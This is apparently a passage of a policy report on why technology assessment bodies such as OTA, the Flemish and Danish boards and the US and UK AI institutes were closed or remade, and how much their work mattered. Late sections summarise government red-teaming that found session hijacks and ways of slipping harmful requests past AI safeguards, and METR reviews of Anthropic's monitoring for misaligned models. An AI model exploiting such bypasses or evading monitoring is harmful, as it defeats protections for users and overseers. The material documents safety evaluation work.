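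The House first rejected the amendment by 213 to 214, according to AIP's *Office of Technology Assessment Survives First Vote* (1995). Democrats protested that the Republican leadership had ignored two Democrats who were trying to vote, and the next day the leaders agreed to set the result aside and hold the vote again. The amendment then passed by 220 to 204, as the Congressional Record's *Legislative Branch Appropriations Act, 1996* (1995) shows, although Packard had just told members that the Speaker, Newt Gingrich, strongly opposed it. The Congressional Research Service is therefore right only about the final law. Its report quotes a Senate committee acknowledging that the House had adopted the transfer.

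Both attempts to save OTA took money from a larger agency. Houghton had to take his $15 million from the Library of Congress, which includes CRS. Packard said this would eliminate 306 jobs at the Library, and that the Librarian had called him twice to urge a no vote. In the Senate, Hollings and five others, including the Republicans Orrin Hatch and Ted Stevens, proposed keeping OTA open on $15 million while the Librarian planned a merger of OTA, GAO and the Government Printing Office. Mack objected that this would take another $7 million from GAO, which was already losing $68 million. The Senate rejected the plan 54 to 45 on July 20, according to AIP's *Senate Votes to Terminate OTA; Action Shifts to Conference Committee* (1995). The final bill still cut GAO by $75 million.

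Negotiators from the two chambers dropped OTA's $15 million on July 27. Their compromise went back to each chamber for a single vote on Congress's whole budget, so members could now save OTA only by rejecting the entire bill, and few cared enough to do that. Tim Roemer, an Indiana Democrat, had voted for Houghton's plan on both June 21 and June 22. In September, according to the Congressional Record's *Conference Report on H.R. 1854, Legislative Branch Appropriations Act, 1996* (1995), he said this would be the first bill of its kind he had supported, and he listed the cut to OTA among its merits. David Obey, the senior Democrat on the Appropriations Committee, had also voted to keep OTA, and he too said he supported the bill's cuts.

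President Clinton vetoed the bill in October because he objected to Congress settling its own budget before everyone else's, not because he disagreed with its contents. He signed an identical bill in November, but OTA had closed by then. The Los Angeles Times' *Congress' Own 'Think Tank' Falls Victim to Cuts by GOP* (1995) asked whether the office had been vital or had largely repeated work available elsewhere, and said it was too early to know.

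Congress provided $3.6 million to close OTA but left its founding law in place. Repeal was unnecessary because an agency cannot operate without money, and it would have required a separate debate on whether Congress should have such an office at all. Lack of money has remained the obstacle to reviving OTA. When Representatives Mark Takano and Bill Foster later tried to attach its revival to a spending bill, House Republicans blocked them by 217 votes to 195, according to FedScoop's *Attempt to reinstate the congressional technology office falls flat in House*.

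### Flanders divides the work and loses half of it

The Flemish parliament created its institute by decree in July 2000. Legislators from the various parties held half of its sixteen board seats, and experts held the rest. With four to six researchers, it was far smaller than OTA.

In November 2010 the parliament's Bureau, which manages its affairs, set up a working group of politicians to evaluate the technology institute, a peace research institute and the children's rights commissioner's office, all attached to parliament. The group's Green member quit in May 2011, complaining that colleagues were prejudiced and had jumped to the conclusion that the institutes should close. On October 24, 2011, the Bureau decided to close the technology institute by December 31, 2012.

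According to EPTA, the decision separated the institute's advisory work from its research. The Bureau suggested giving the advisory work to a committee of legislators and scientists, like the one in Catalonia. It wanted parliament to stop the research because it believed parliament should not finance work that others could do better. Within months parliament had abandoned the idea of a committee, and the advisory work ended. In July 2012 the regional government moved the research to the technological research organization VITO and gave the staff the chance to work there.

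In *De- and Re-Institutionalizing Technology Assessment in Contemporary Knowledge-Based Economies*, Delvenne, Charlier and colleagues emphasize party politics. In the 1980s the Flemish government promoted high technology as the region's economic future. Trade unions and socialists complained that the campaign neglected the technology's social effects, and the government set up a foundation for technology assessment to satisfy them. Socialists and Greens later led the push for the parliamentary institute. Delvenne and colleagues argue that assessors tend to play down such political ties and present their work as useful to everyone, which leaves them poorly prepared when politicians see it differently.

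The institute's origins may have weakened its support on the right, but they cannot explain why it closed when it did. The Greens had left the regional government years earlier, the socialists were still in it in 2011, and no new majority had just taken office. As far as the published accounts show, the working group was not responding to a scandal or an unpopular report.

### Denmark turns a public board into a foundation

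According to EPTA's account from October 2012, Danish legislators valued the Danish Board of Technology's work but had less and less use for it. Over the previous ten years, Danish politics had hardened into left and right blocs that talked and acted together less often. Independent assessments are most useful to politicians who have to persuade someone outside their own camp, so demand for them fell. Requests for parliamentary hearings had dropped sharply in the previous five years.

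The public did not defend the Board either. Delvenne and colleagues cite the Danish scholar Maja Horst, who argues that public debate about technology lost momentum after the state created a permanent institution for it. Danes came to take such debate for granted, and many had never heard of the Board, though it was well known among specialists abroad.

The restructuring of the Danish Board of Technology dates from 2011. That October a center-left coalition took office after ten years of governments from the right. The Board lost its regular state funding and became a private foundation in 2012. The timing fits the idea that new majorities close assessment bodies, but not the idea that the left protects them.

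The foundation planned to build closer ties with individual parliamentary committees in 2013 and 2014. It is now only an associate of EPTA, which suggests that the old relationship with parliament did not recover. Denmark lost a public body with a legal duty to serve parliament. The foundation, now called Democracy X, is free to choose its projects but must find funding for them, so it cannot count on being able to study a subject that no funder cares about.

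### The American AI institute changes its mission

The Biden administration set up the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023 inside NIST, the federal standards agency. Congress had not established it by law, so the next administration could remake it without new legislation. In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, Trump's commerce secretary, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He presented the change as a break from using safety to justify regulation. The center would still test models for dangers to national security, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. It would also assess foreign models and oppose foreign rules that the administration considered a burden on American companies.

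Much of the testing continued, and the center's position has since grown stronger. It reached agreements with more developers in 2026. That September, the White House asked that new models be held back from British testers, which suggests that officials thought seeing a model first was worth some friction with an ally. The center has changed its name twice but still has no statute of its own.

Unlike OTA in 1995, the institute had powerful outside supporters. In October 2024 a large group of technology companies and nonprofits asked Congress to write it into law. Companies benefit from having one office in Washington that can test their products using classified knowledge, particularly if that office cannot punish them. Their support probably helped the testing program survive, though it may also have made it easier for the new administration to turn an institute for public safety into a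 contact point for industry.

### The five explanations compared

The table compares the explanations with the four cases and the two survivors. "None found" means the accounts used here record no such complaint or change, though there may have been one.

| Body and outcome | Perceived bias | Cost | Duplication | Too few users | New party in power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTA, closed 1995 | Long-standing complaint | Yes | Main argument | Disputed | Yes |
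| Flemish institute, closed 2012 | None found | Objection in principle | Yes | Unclear | No |
| Danish Board, private since 2012 | None found | Unclear | None found | Yes | Yes |
| US AI institute, remade 2025 | Yes | None found | None found | No | Yes |
| GAO, cut in 1995 but kept | Not the main argument | Yes | None found | No | Yes |
| British AI institute, kept and renamed | None found | None found | None found | No | Yes |

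Republicans had complained for years that OTA was politically biased, above all in its work on missile defense. The New Atlantis' *Science and Congress*, a 2004 history of the office, calls this belief the most significant reason Republicans opposed bringing it back. But their reasons for closing it may have been different. In the June 1995 exchanges over Fazio's and Houghton's amendments, Packard did not accuse OTA of bias, and Henry Hyde, a prominent conservative, spoke in favor of Houghton's plan.

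Granger Morgan, an engineer and former OTA staff member, has given two explanations for OTA's closure. The Center for Study of Responsive Law (2026) quotes an article he wrote soon after the decision, in which he said that the office was small and "got lost in the dust" of the rush to downsize. He now also blames its highly visible work on subjects such as missile defense. The explanations could both be true if the dispute over that work had left OTA with fewer supporters when it faced closure. However, Denmark and Flanders closed their bodies without any recorded accusation of bias, and the American AI institute, which did face one, kept its testers.

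OTA's budget was about 1 percent of the $2.18 billion that Congress gave itself for 1996, and closing the office provided roughly a tenth of that year's savings. GAO lost more than three times as much money and survived. *The Death of an Agency*, by the political scientist Bruce Bimber (1998), argues that Congress chose OTA because its budget was tiny, few people had heard of it, and it had no constituency. The new majority had promised to abolish whole agencies, which is hard to do, and OTA was an easy one to close. Packard more or less agreed when he told the House that the vote would show whether members were serious about shrinking their own branch first. OTA's small budget therefore made it vulnerable, because closing it saved little money but still let Congress show that it was cutting itself.

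The charge that OTA duplicated other agencies' work can be tested against what happened after it closed. The House Appropriations Committee expected the Congressional Research Service (CRS), GAO, the National Academies and universities to take over whatever part of OTA's work was necessary. GAO did not publish a technology assessment until 2002. Congress turned to the National Academies more often at first, but CRS reports that its use of them soon fell back to the earlier level. If other agencies had already been doing OTA's work, seven years probably would not have passed before one of them published anything similar. The gap also weakens the case made by OTA's admirers, because Congress managed without a replacement for most of that time and did not seem to be in a hurry to find one.

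The Federation of American Scientists claimed in October 2026 that OTA closed because too few members of Congress ever used it. Low use was likely under the rules, since normally only committees could request studies. But members who did use the office, including Republicans, defended it. Michael Oxley of Ohio told the House that he had asked OTA to estimate what a new wiretapping law would cost telephone companies, because the companies and the FBI disagreed, and that he already had preliminary results. He was also counting on OTA for help with the law on cleaning up toxic waste.

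A House majority then voted to keep the office, which is hard to explain if almost no one wanted it. The Federation's claim holds up better if narrowed to say that OTA had enough supporters to win a vote but too few who would give up anything else to save it. Roemer and Obey are examples.

Congress depended more on the Congressional Budget Office than on OTA. The fiscal 1996 budget that closed OTA gave the Budget Office $1.1 million more and thirteen more positions. Earlier in 1995, the new majority had passed a law that let members object to bills imposing large costs on states. That law could not work without the Budget Office's estimates of those costs, whereas no bill had to wait for an OTA report.

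Demand for technology assessment has also failed where there was much less party conflict over the subject. In the Belgian region of Wallonia, a science policy council took on technology assessment in 1994 and completed four studies. Delvenne and colleagues report that it stopped in 2002 because neither the parliament nor the government had ever asked it for an assessment. Demand doesn't have to come from legislators, though. The American AI institute's most important users are companies and security officials.

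**A new party in power.** Three of the four bodies that were closed or remade lost their old form soon after power changed hands, but power also changed hands above both survivors. GAO faced the same Congress as OTA. Mack said that GAO's head was unhappy about losing a quarter of his budget over two years, but worked out a plan for the cuts with the people imposing them. OTA's supporters offered a cut of about a third, and the leadership still preferred to close it. In Britain, Labour replaced the Conservatives in July 2024 and kept the AI Safety Institute, renaming it the AI Security Institute in February 2025 and later promising it more money. A change of power gives politicians an opportunity to end a body they did not create, but whether they do so seems to depend on what they would lose.

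### Whether neutrality left OTA without defenders

Bimber's *The Politics of Expertise in Congress* starts from OTA's survival and treats the office's neutrality as a strategy as well as a professional ideal. Advisers who serve one president gain by supporting his policies, but OTA served rival committees and a board with equal numbers from each party. Taking a side would have pleased some of them and angered others, so OTA did better by setting out options and letting them choose.

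*The Political Economy of Expertise*, an essay in Cato Unbound, a libertarian think tank's online magazine, argues that neutrality left OTA with few enemies but no constituency to defend it when the cuts came, and that the office might have survived if it had leaned toward one party. Kunkle had warned in 1995 that an office that avoids every controversy "risks becoming invisible."

Taking sides would not have helped OTA, though the warning about invisibility is fair. Democrats controlled the House from OTA's founding until 1995, and the Senate for most of that time, so a partisan OTA would almost certainly have leaned toward them. The Republican majority of 1995 would then have seen it as an opponent's agency. The same Congress kept the Congressional Budget Office and CRS, which were also supposed to be neutral. Members of both parties relied on them for cost estimates and quick answers.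 OTA's neutrality would have been less dangerous if more members had depended on it in the same way.

### How far six cases can go

With only six cases, it is much easier to show that an explanation is incomplete than to show which explanation matters most. The survivors show that a new majority does not necessarily close an assessment body, and Denmark and Flanders show that a body can lose its place without a public fight over bias. Nobody can calculate from these cases how much a larger budget or a wider range of users would have improved OTA's chances, because nearly all the suspected causes were present together in 1995 and they are not independent. For example, a body that one party distrusts will also have fewer users.

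The choice of cases adds to the difficulty because historians tend to study closures. An office such as Germany's TAB, which has worked for the Bundestag under several governments, rarely appears in this argument because nothing dramatic happened to it. A better study would follow every assessment body through every change of government and record which ones lost money, staff or independence.

Most of the sources also have a stake in technology assessment. EPTA is a network of assessment bodies, one of the Walloon researchers campaigned for an institute in his own region, and the Federation wants Congress to reopen OTA. The people who closed these bodies mostly left speeches and official decisions, and politicians tend to give the reasons that sound best in public. They may cite duplication, for example, when the real reason is that few people would miss the body.

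GAO's science team may soon provide another case, since the House committee's proposed 2027 cut to GAO matches the 25 percent reduction Congress planned in 1995. The team has much the same protection that Houghton sought for OTA inside CRS, because it belongs to an agency that members of both parties rely on for audits. But GAO's managers could still quietly shrink the team to protect the auditors.

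## Whether assessments changed decisions

Too few members of Congress were willing to give up anything to save OTA, but that does not show whether its studies changed what Congress did. An office with few supporters can still produce a study that stops a bad program, and a committee can rely for years on an office that only confirms its opinions.

### Three kinds of influence

GAO can count how many of its recommendations agencies adopt, but OTA could not, because it stopped making recommendations after its first assessment, according to former OTA assistant director Peter Blair in Statecraft's *How to Assess the Future's Technologies*. It listed options instead, and these covered most of what Congress might do, so almost any vote would match one of them.

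European assessors developed a broader measure of impact in the early 2000s in a project called TAMI, which also produced the 2004 definition of technology assessment. They counted any change in what the people involved in a debate know, think or do. For example, a study of face recognition at borders raises knowledge if officials learn that the software makes more mistakes with some groups of travelers. It forms opinions if the police and civil liberties groups reconsider their positions, or if a committee puts the subject on its agenda. It starts action if the legislature funds more research, opens a consultation or passes a law.

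The TAMI group distinguished impact from success, which may mean only that a client was pleased, and from resonance, which is any visible reaction, such as a newspaper story. Most of the figures cited by supporters of the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) measure output or resonance. In OTA's *Annual Report to the Congress* (1996), Amo Houghton, the last chairman of its board, notes that the government's printer sold 48,000 OTA reports in 1980 and that OTA's staff, at their busiest, testified more than once a week, but neither figure shows that anyone changed their mind.

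To show that an assessment changed a decision, a researcher has to work out what would have happened without it. This is difficult because legislators also hear from ministries, companies, campaigners and their own parties, and a study rarely contains an idea that nobody else has proposed. Legislators who decide after reading a study cite it in the same way as those who decide first and then look for a study to quote.

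Researchers have usually tried to get around this by interviewing assessors and their clients. The TAMI group knew of only a few such studies, including one from 1978 and one from 1991. These found that policymakers seldom used an assessment to guide a particular decision, but often gained a wider view of the problem or changed their priorities. Interview answers can be biased, since assessors want to have mattered and politicians like to think they made up their own minds. The results also depend on whom the researcher asks. Blair recalls that committee staff "devoured" OTA's reports while most members read a one-page summary at best, so a survey of members would miss much of the reports' use.

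The advisory council of the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) once studied how Congress and the public used the office's work. In an annual report from the mid-1980s, OTA wrote that Congress had shown confidence in the office by asking it to choose the members of a new commission on Medicare's payments to hospitals. The request shows that Congress trusted OTA to be fair, which is valuable, but not that a report affected a decision.

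### Lie detectors, 1983 to 1988

OTA's study of lie detectors is one of the best-documented cases. In February 1983 Jack Brooks, the Democrat who chaired the House Committee on Government Operations, asked OTA to review the scientific evidence on the tests, with the support of Frank Horton, the committee's senior Republican. In March President Reagan ordered agencies to let investigators of leaks require employees to take a lie detector test. In June the Defense Department proposed using the tests to screen staff who needed access to certain secrets. Employees who refused could be penalized under either policy.

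OTA presented its findings at a hearing on October 19, a little over eight months after the request and much faster than it finished a typical full assessment. It published them in *Scientific Validity of Polygraph Testing* (1983). The staff found 28 acceptable studies of lie detectors in criminal investigations, in which the tests caught between 17 and 100 percent of the guilty, depending on the study. They found no acceptable research on using the tests to screen employees.

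They also explained why screening would go wrong even with a very good test. If 50 people in a workforce of 1,000 are guilty and the test is right 95 percent of the time, it will catch about 47 of the 50. It will also accuse about 47 of the 950 innocent people, so half of those who fail will be innocent.

The House Committee on Government Operations' *The Administration's Initiatives to Expand Polygraph Use and Impose Lifelong Censorship* (1983) relied heavily on OTA's study. It concluded that science did not support the planned uses of the polygraph and that the government should drop them. But the committee had already found in 1965 and 1976 that lie detectors lacked scientific support, and in 1976 it had called for federal agencies to stop using them. Brooks had also persuaded the House in July, before OTA finished, to delay the Defense Department's plan until April 1984. The study gave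 the committee newer evidence and a clear argument for a view it already held. Six Republicans still dissented, including Robert Walker, who later complained that OTA's reports came too late.

In early 1984 the administration suspended Reagan's lie detector rule, along with another part of the same order, which required officials with access to the most sensitive intelligence to submit their writings for government review for the rest of their lives. OTA had not studied the review requirement, so general opposition in Congress probably influenced the decision more than the science of lie detection did.

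OTA's work came up in the House again four years later, in a debate on polygraph testing by private employers. According to the Congressional Record's *Employee Polygraph Protection Act* (1987), Alan Wheat, who opened the debate for the majority, told members that OTA's studies showed the tests were "no better than 85 percent" reliable. But OTA had concluded that the research supported no single figure. Opponents raised arguments that could not be settled by OTA's review. George Darden said that employers needed the tests to fight theft and should be able to use them under federal standards, and others pointed out that 41 states already had their own laws.

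In 1988 Congress passed the act, which stopped most private employers from using lie detectors to screen job applicants but exempted the government, whose plans had prompted the study. On TAMI's scale, OTA clearly raised knowledge and gave one side arguments. It probably also helped to start action, although states had been legislating for years and Wheat's speech shows how much a finding can change by the time legislators vote.

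### Claims that OTA saved money

Edward Kennedy, the board's vice chairman, wrote in the same final annual report that OTA had saved the government its cost many times over. io9's *A Key Reason Why U.S. Politicians Don't Understand Science* puts the savings at more than $350 million on computers for the Social Security Administration, tens of billions on synthetic fuels, and $10 million on Agent Orange, a herbicide that American forces used in Vietnam. It does not explain how these figures were calculated.

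The computer claim at least refers to a real program. Social Security announced a plan in 1982 to modernize its systems, and by the time the Office of Technology Assessment (1986) reviewed it that October, the projected cost was nearly $1 billion. OTA was not the only critic. A month earlier, GAO's *ADP Workstations* (1986) had urged the agency to reconsider a $64 million order of furniture for computer workstations, which it found far exceeded the agency's needs. If Social Security later spent less, GAO shares the credit with anyone else who was pressing the agency to economize.

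The claim about synthetic fuels is weaker. Congress created the Synthetic Fuels Corporation in 1980 to subsidize substitutes for imported oil and gas, such as fuel made from coal or shale, and abolished it at the end of 1985. By then oil had become much cheaper, which removed most of the case for the subsidies, and the Reagan administration had little enthusiasm for them. OTA's studies may have helped members see that the program was failing, but they saved tens of billions of dollars only if Congress would otherwise have kept spending as oil prices fell. Houghton's list of OTA's achievements also includes its part in the debate on the 1980 law that set up the corporation, so OTA's admirers have credited it with contributing both to that debate and to the corporation's abolition.

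A third case concerns proposals in 1989 for Medicare, the health program for older Americans, to pay for cholesterol screening. Clyde Behney, who headed OTA's health division, said his staff estimated the cost at $5 billion and could not show that the tests would make older people healthier. Congress did not fund the screening. The analysis addressed the decision Congress was making at the time and went against what health organizations and many members wanted, which makes an effect more plausible than in the lie detector case. But this account comes from the official in charge of the work, and the $5 billion cost alone might have deterred Congress. Medicare began paying for cholesterol tests in 2005, so the saving lasted about fifteen years.

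### Missile defense and help with bills

People who admire OTA disagree about whether its work on missile defense had any influence. The Scientist's *Can the Office of Technology Assessment Be Privatized* cites it as one of the occasional reports that clearly affected a decision. Representative Bill Foster, a physicist, has treated it as advice that Congress ignored, saying in Physics Today's *The dream of a more science-savvy Congress refuses to die* (2020) that reading OTA's report could have saved $25 billion on Reagan's planned shield against nuclear missiles.

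OTA published a background paper on the plan in 1984 and fuller assessments in 1985 and 1988, all skeptical. They provoked a fierce argument. Senator Jesse Helms called the work "pernicious and distorted" in 1988, according to the Congressional Research Service. Congress kept funding the program, though it gave Reagan less than he requested. The reports shaped the debate and may have helped those who wanted to trim the budget, but they did not persuade Congress to abandon the plan. Foster's figure also depends on the assumption that members funded missile defense because they misunderstood the physics. Many supported it for strategic reasons, or because they wanted the research whether or not the whole shield would work.

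OTA may have had more effect through quiet work on the details of bills. Blair says that when Congress was revising the Clean Air Act in the late 1980s, OTA's initial assessment led committee staff from both parties to call on its analysts, who ran models to show whether a clause would affect a particular state. Senator Ted Stevens called them "shared staff". Blair also remembers electric utilities warning John Dingell, who chaired the House energy committee, that competition would make the power system collapse. OTA studied the question and found that competition was technically possible if Congress introduced it carefully. Congress opened the wholesale electricity market to more competition in 1992.

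This is one participant's memory, decades later, of work he was proud of. But such help is rarely cited, so counting references to reports would miss it.

### Danish, Dutch and German cases

Richard Sclove credits Danish consensus conferences of the late 1980s with influencing three parliamentary decisions. Parliament excluded genetically modified animals from the government's first biotechnology research program, allowed food irradiation only for dried spices, and limited the use of genetic tests by employers and insurers.

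The first two decisions are the easiest to trace, because each came just after a lay panel had considered the same question, in 1987 and 1989. A conference report could also reach members of parliament in their own building before they had taken a public position. Even so, it is unclear whether the panels changed either decision. Denmark had passed one of the world's first laws on genetic engineering in 1986, before the first conference, and a parliament that was already so cautious might have decided the same way without them. The panels may have mattered more by showing members that caution had support among people with no stake in the issue.

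The Dutch Rathenau Institute began a broader project in 2002 on food genomics, the use of genetic research in farming and nutrition. Until then, officials and scientists had mostly directed the research. The institute mapped the field, commissioned five essays on its possible social effects, and tested the drafts on scientists before discussing them at a conference with businesses and campaigners. At a final public hearing, five members of parliament questioned ten experts and representatives of industry and other groups. The project reached legislators directly and brought more people into the debate. It clearly counts as raising knowledge and perhaps as forming opinions, but a hearing does not commit members of parliament to anything.

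In 2011, Germany's TAB published a study of what would happen if electricity failed over a wide area for a long time. TAB warned that within a few days the authorities could no longer guarantee essential supplies to everyone in the affected area. Germans returned to the study eleven years later, when they feared power cuts in the winter of 2022. To show that it changed spending or law, someone would have to review later decisions on emergency planning and work out which ones officials would have made anyway.

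### What AI institutes' tests have changed

Tests can leave clearer evidence than reports, because a tester can show that an attack works, wait for the developer to fix the weakness, and repeat the attack. Two developers described such fixes in September 2025.

OpenAI said the American center found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a version of its chatbot that can operate a computer. An attacker who combined them with other tricks could take over a user's session about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day. It also said that the British institute sent it more than a dozen detailed reports on ways around its protections against biological misuse, and that some led to engineering changes.

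Anthropic reported that government testers had found a way to disguise harmful requests so that they got past its filters on many subjects. The company said it redesigned that part of its safeguards instead of blocking that one method.

These are good examples of institutes influencing safeguards, because each involves a specific flaw, a known finder and a specific fix that followed quickly. The developers might have found the same weaknesses later, through their own testers or outside researchers, so the institutes may mainly have sped up the repairs. The evidence comes from companies that benefit from appearing cooperative, and it concerns institutes that need to show results. The changes also suited the developers, who did not want attackers hijacking their products.

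Tests that changed a release are much harder to find. Neither company said that these findings had delayed a model. Anthropic had already announced its decision to keep Mythos from the public when the British institute published its results on the model, so those results cannot explain the decision. Anthropic could have received private findings earlier, but outsiders cannot tell.

Tests have also begun to shape political opinion. In autumn 2025 the American center compared models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, with American ones. It found that a common trick made DeepSeek's most secure model comply with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, presented the comparison as proof that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. The president's AI plan had called for evaluations of this kind, so the results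 supported existing administration policy, much as OTA's review had supported Brooks.

The British institute's recent letter to Andy Burnham has entered the political debate too, but it is too soon to expect a law.

### Features that went with influence

In the best-supported cases, the client could act on the assessment. Brooks's committee, the committees revising the Clean Air Act and the Danish parliament each had a decision to make, and the AI developers could change their own software overnight. When Russell Peterson, OTA's second director, drew up his own list of priorities in the late 1970s, the committee chairmen on his board objected that it would use up staff they needed for their own requests. Having a client who could act was the feature that most often went with influence, but it also makes influence hardest to prove. Clients tend to ask about things on which they already have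 an opinion, so a client like Brooks might have done the same without the study.

Timing mattered nearly as much. OTA reported on lie detectors while Brooks's delay was in force, and on cholesterol before Congress had committed any money. The TAMI group thought assessors had the best chance of influencing decisions when a technology was new and positions were still open, or when a dispute was stuck, and the worst chance once companies had invested heavily. An office can also prepare early. Blair says OTA began its electricity study partly to prepare for a fight its staff and board expected, which is how it had an answer ready for Dingell.

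OpenAI and Anthropic acted on reports that the public never saw, so assessments can have an immediate effect without being published. Publication mattered more over time. OTA issued a study of oil tanker safety in 1975 and reissued it in 1990, after the *Exxon Valdez* spilled oil off Alaska. Wheat could quote the lie detector review in 1987 because it was public, and anyone who reads the review can see that he got it wrong. Outsiders cannot check the 2025 fixes in the same way, because the testers' reports remain with the companies and the two governments.

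## Who controls the assessor: politicians, ministries and companies

People can usually control an assessment without rewriting its conclusions, by choosing the questions, choosing or paying the people who answer them, or deciding what evidence those people may see and publish.

Control of the agenda is the hardest to spot because no report is written. The committee chairmen who favored the superconducting super collider, for example, did not ask OTA to study it. Control through staff and money works slowly, as an institute whose contract is up for renewal learns which subjects its funder likes. Control of evidence matters most when one party has nearly all the facts, as an AI developer does about an unreleased model.

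A client can ask for a study of a decision it faces without capturing the assessor, and assessments have had the most influence when the client could act on them. The problem arises when the client, or the organization under study, can decide the findings as well as the question.

### The crisis of 1977

Congress wanted "competent, unbiased information" from OTA, in the words of the founding law quoted by the Congressional Research Service, and gave each party half the seats on the board. This kept either party from outvoting the other but did not stop individual members from placing their own aides inside the office. An aide with a say in hiring analysts or filling an advisory panel can steer a study long before anyone writes a draft.

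By 1977, according to the Federation of American Scientists, the accusation that Senator Edward Kennedy was seizing control of OTA had reached a *New York Times* column. Emilio Daddario, the founding director, and the board's Republican vice chair had both resigned, and appropriators had cut OTA's funding. The accusation could harm the office even if nobody found a distorted study, because Republicans who believed that a Democratic senator chose the staff had reason to doubt every report the staff wrote.

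The board repaired the damage by giving up its role in hiring and in choosing advisory panels, but it still controlled the agenda. Russell Peterson, who succeeded Daddario and tried to set his own priorities, lasted less than a year, according to Cato Unbound. John Gibbons, who became director in 1979, kept the office out of partisan fights and refused to endorse legislative proposals. In a 1988 headline, the Associated Press called OTA a "nonpartisan player", and in 1991 a joint project of the American Enterprise Institute and the Brookings Institution found that members of both parties considered it highly credible.

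The repair took most of a decade and involved a concession. Members could no longer pick the office's staff, but the powerful ones could still decide what it would not study. Cato Unbound argues that under Gibbons the office turned from assessing technology to gathering information for its masters. That is too harsh, since the office published skeptical work on missile defense under Gibbons, though he did accept Congress's right to choose the questions.

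### The Pentagon's request in 1984

The missile defense paper tested whether OTA could resist the executive. In March 1983 President Reagan called for a way to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". In April 1984 OTA published a background paper by Ashton Carter, a physicist who later became defense secretary, on using lasers and particle beams in space to destroy missiles soon after launch. Carter, who had access to classified studies, concluded that the prospect of a perfect or nearly perfect defense was too remote to guide public expectations or national policy.

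The Pentagon asked OTA to withdraw the paper. OTA put it to outside reviewers and then declined.

The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, criticized OTA's missile defense work, and supporters of Reagan's program had a good argument against Carter's standard. No weapon works perfectly, and a shield did not have to be perfect to be useful. If it stopped half of an attack, Soviet planners could not know which warheads would get through, and that uncertainty might deter them from attacking. Carter's estimates also rested on assumptions about lasers and Soviet countermeasures that researchers had barely begun to test. On this view, he had shown that the president's most ambitious promise was unrealistic, but newspapers would report this as proof that the research was a waste of money. Because he had written the paper alone, OTA could not point to a panel of opposing experts who had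 argued over every page.

These objections justified a published reply, which the Pentagon was free to write, but they were poor reasons to withdraw the paper. Carter used the standard that Reagan himself had set. The critics also had other chances to persuade OTA, which did fuller assessments in 1985 and 1988.

The Pentagon had to ask because it had no other way to influence OTA. It did not fund the office, choose its director or set its agenda, and the founding law obliged agencies to give OTA the information it requested. The Pentagon could still classify material and so keep it from the public, but it could not delete a conclusion. The members of Congress who funded OTA were divided about missile defense, so they were unlikely to act together to punish the office.

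### Belgian assessment and innovation policy

Funders can shape an assessment body without ever objecting to a report, as Delvenne and colleagues show in their account of Flanders. The regional government set up a foundation there in 1984 to satisfy critics of its high-technology campaign. Unions and employers led the foundation, and its first studies aimed to give early warning of social effects.

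By the 1990s policymakers wanted a more convenient kind of assessment. A 1994 government technology paper called for assessment that "may not slow down or have a negative influence on creativity" and innovation. The government placed assessors inside its own research programs on biotechnology, materials, energy and environmental technology to work directly with the scientists. This had advantages. Scientists began to think critically about their work, and an assessor who raises a problem while a design is still on paper is more likely to change it than one who writes a report afterward.

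But citizens' groups had no regular way into the programs, and the discussion narrowed to subjects that scientists and engineers already considered relevant, mainly safety, health risks and market opportunities. The people who might have asked whether a region needed a given technology were not there, so the government did not have to forbid the question. When Flanders gave the work to an institute attached to its parliament in 2000, it involved the public again but lost the close contact with the laboratories.

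Wallonia's supporters of assessment faced the same condition before they had an institute. In 1991 a trade unionist, Gérard Valenduc, won ministry funding for an exploratory project meant to foster a good climate for innovation, whereas the original idea had been to advise parliament. The 2008 proposal for a Walloon institute promised public debate on technology "without being an obstacle to technological development".

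An elected government may reasonably want new industries, and a ministry that pays for studies can expect them to be useful. Delvenne and colleagues think that technology assessment thrives where governments are investing heavily in research. But an assessor who has promised in advance not to slow anything down cannot tell the government to wait, which is sometimes the right advice. The promise is a much better warning sign than a quarrel over a report, because it appears in the founding documents, where anyone can read it.

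### What METR could see and what it could publish

An AI company can deny its assessors access, a power the Pentagon lacked over OTA. The clearest evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models and checks developers' claims about risk. It is funded by donations and has a conflict-of-interest policy. It takes no pay for its evaluations, according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026). But it does accept access to the companies' models and free tokens, the units in which developers sell model use, and it needs both for its research. A developer that fell out with METR could therefore deprive it of research tools as well as models to assess.

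METR has nonetheless criticized its hosts. In a May review, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research, but found that the company's report did not establish this. Anthropic had relied on a survey of a small sample of staff and had counted one missing answer as a "no". The reviewers were persuaded mainly by other evidence, including their own tests of the model. They published their original review alongside an updated one that took account of Anthropic's planned corrections.

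Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* with only Anthropic's internal report to work from, and the company could cut any part of their review or veto it altogether. It cut nothing, and the reviewers say they changed no conclusions, though they adjusted some wording and improved a method after the company commented. They agreed that the risk of catastrophe from models acting against their developers' intentions was low, mainly because the models were not capable enough. They also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, because they had read examples that the company left out of the public report.

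Anthropic then gave METR much deeper access. For about 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October, METR's staff studied internal data and interviewed employees to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI probably accounted for most of the speedup.

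The terms had improved too. Anthropic could still remove non-public information, but METR could tell readers when it did so and whether the findings depended on the missing material. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR still published its main conclusions, along with a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some of the cuts were hard even to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect.

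The review with the harsher terms was published in full, while the one with better terms lost most of its evidence. The likely reason is that a company has more to hide when an assessor has seen more. Ranking evaluators by how little the companies cut would therefore put the shallow review above the thorough one. The same caution applies to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, in which METR reported no important cuts beyond those it had marked.

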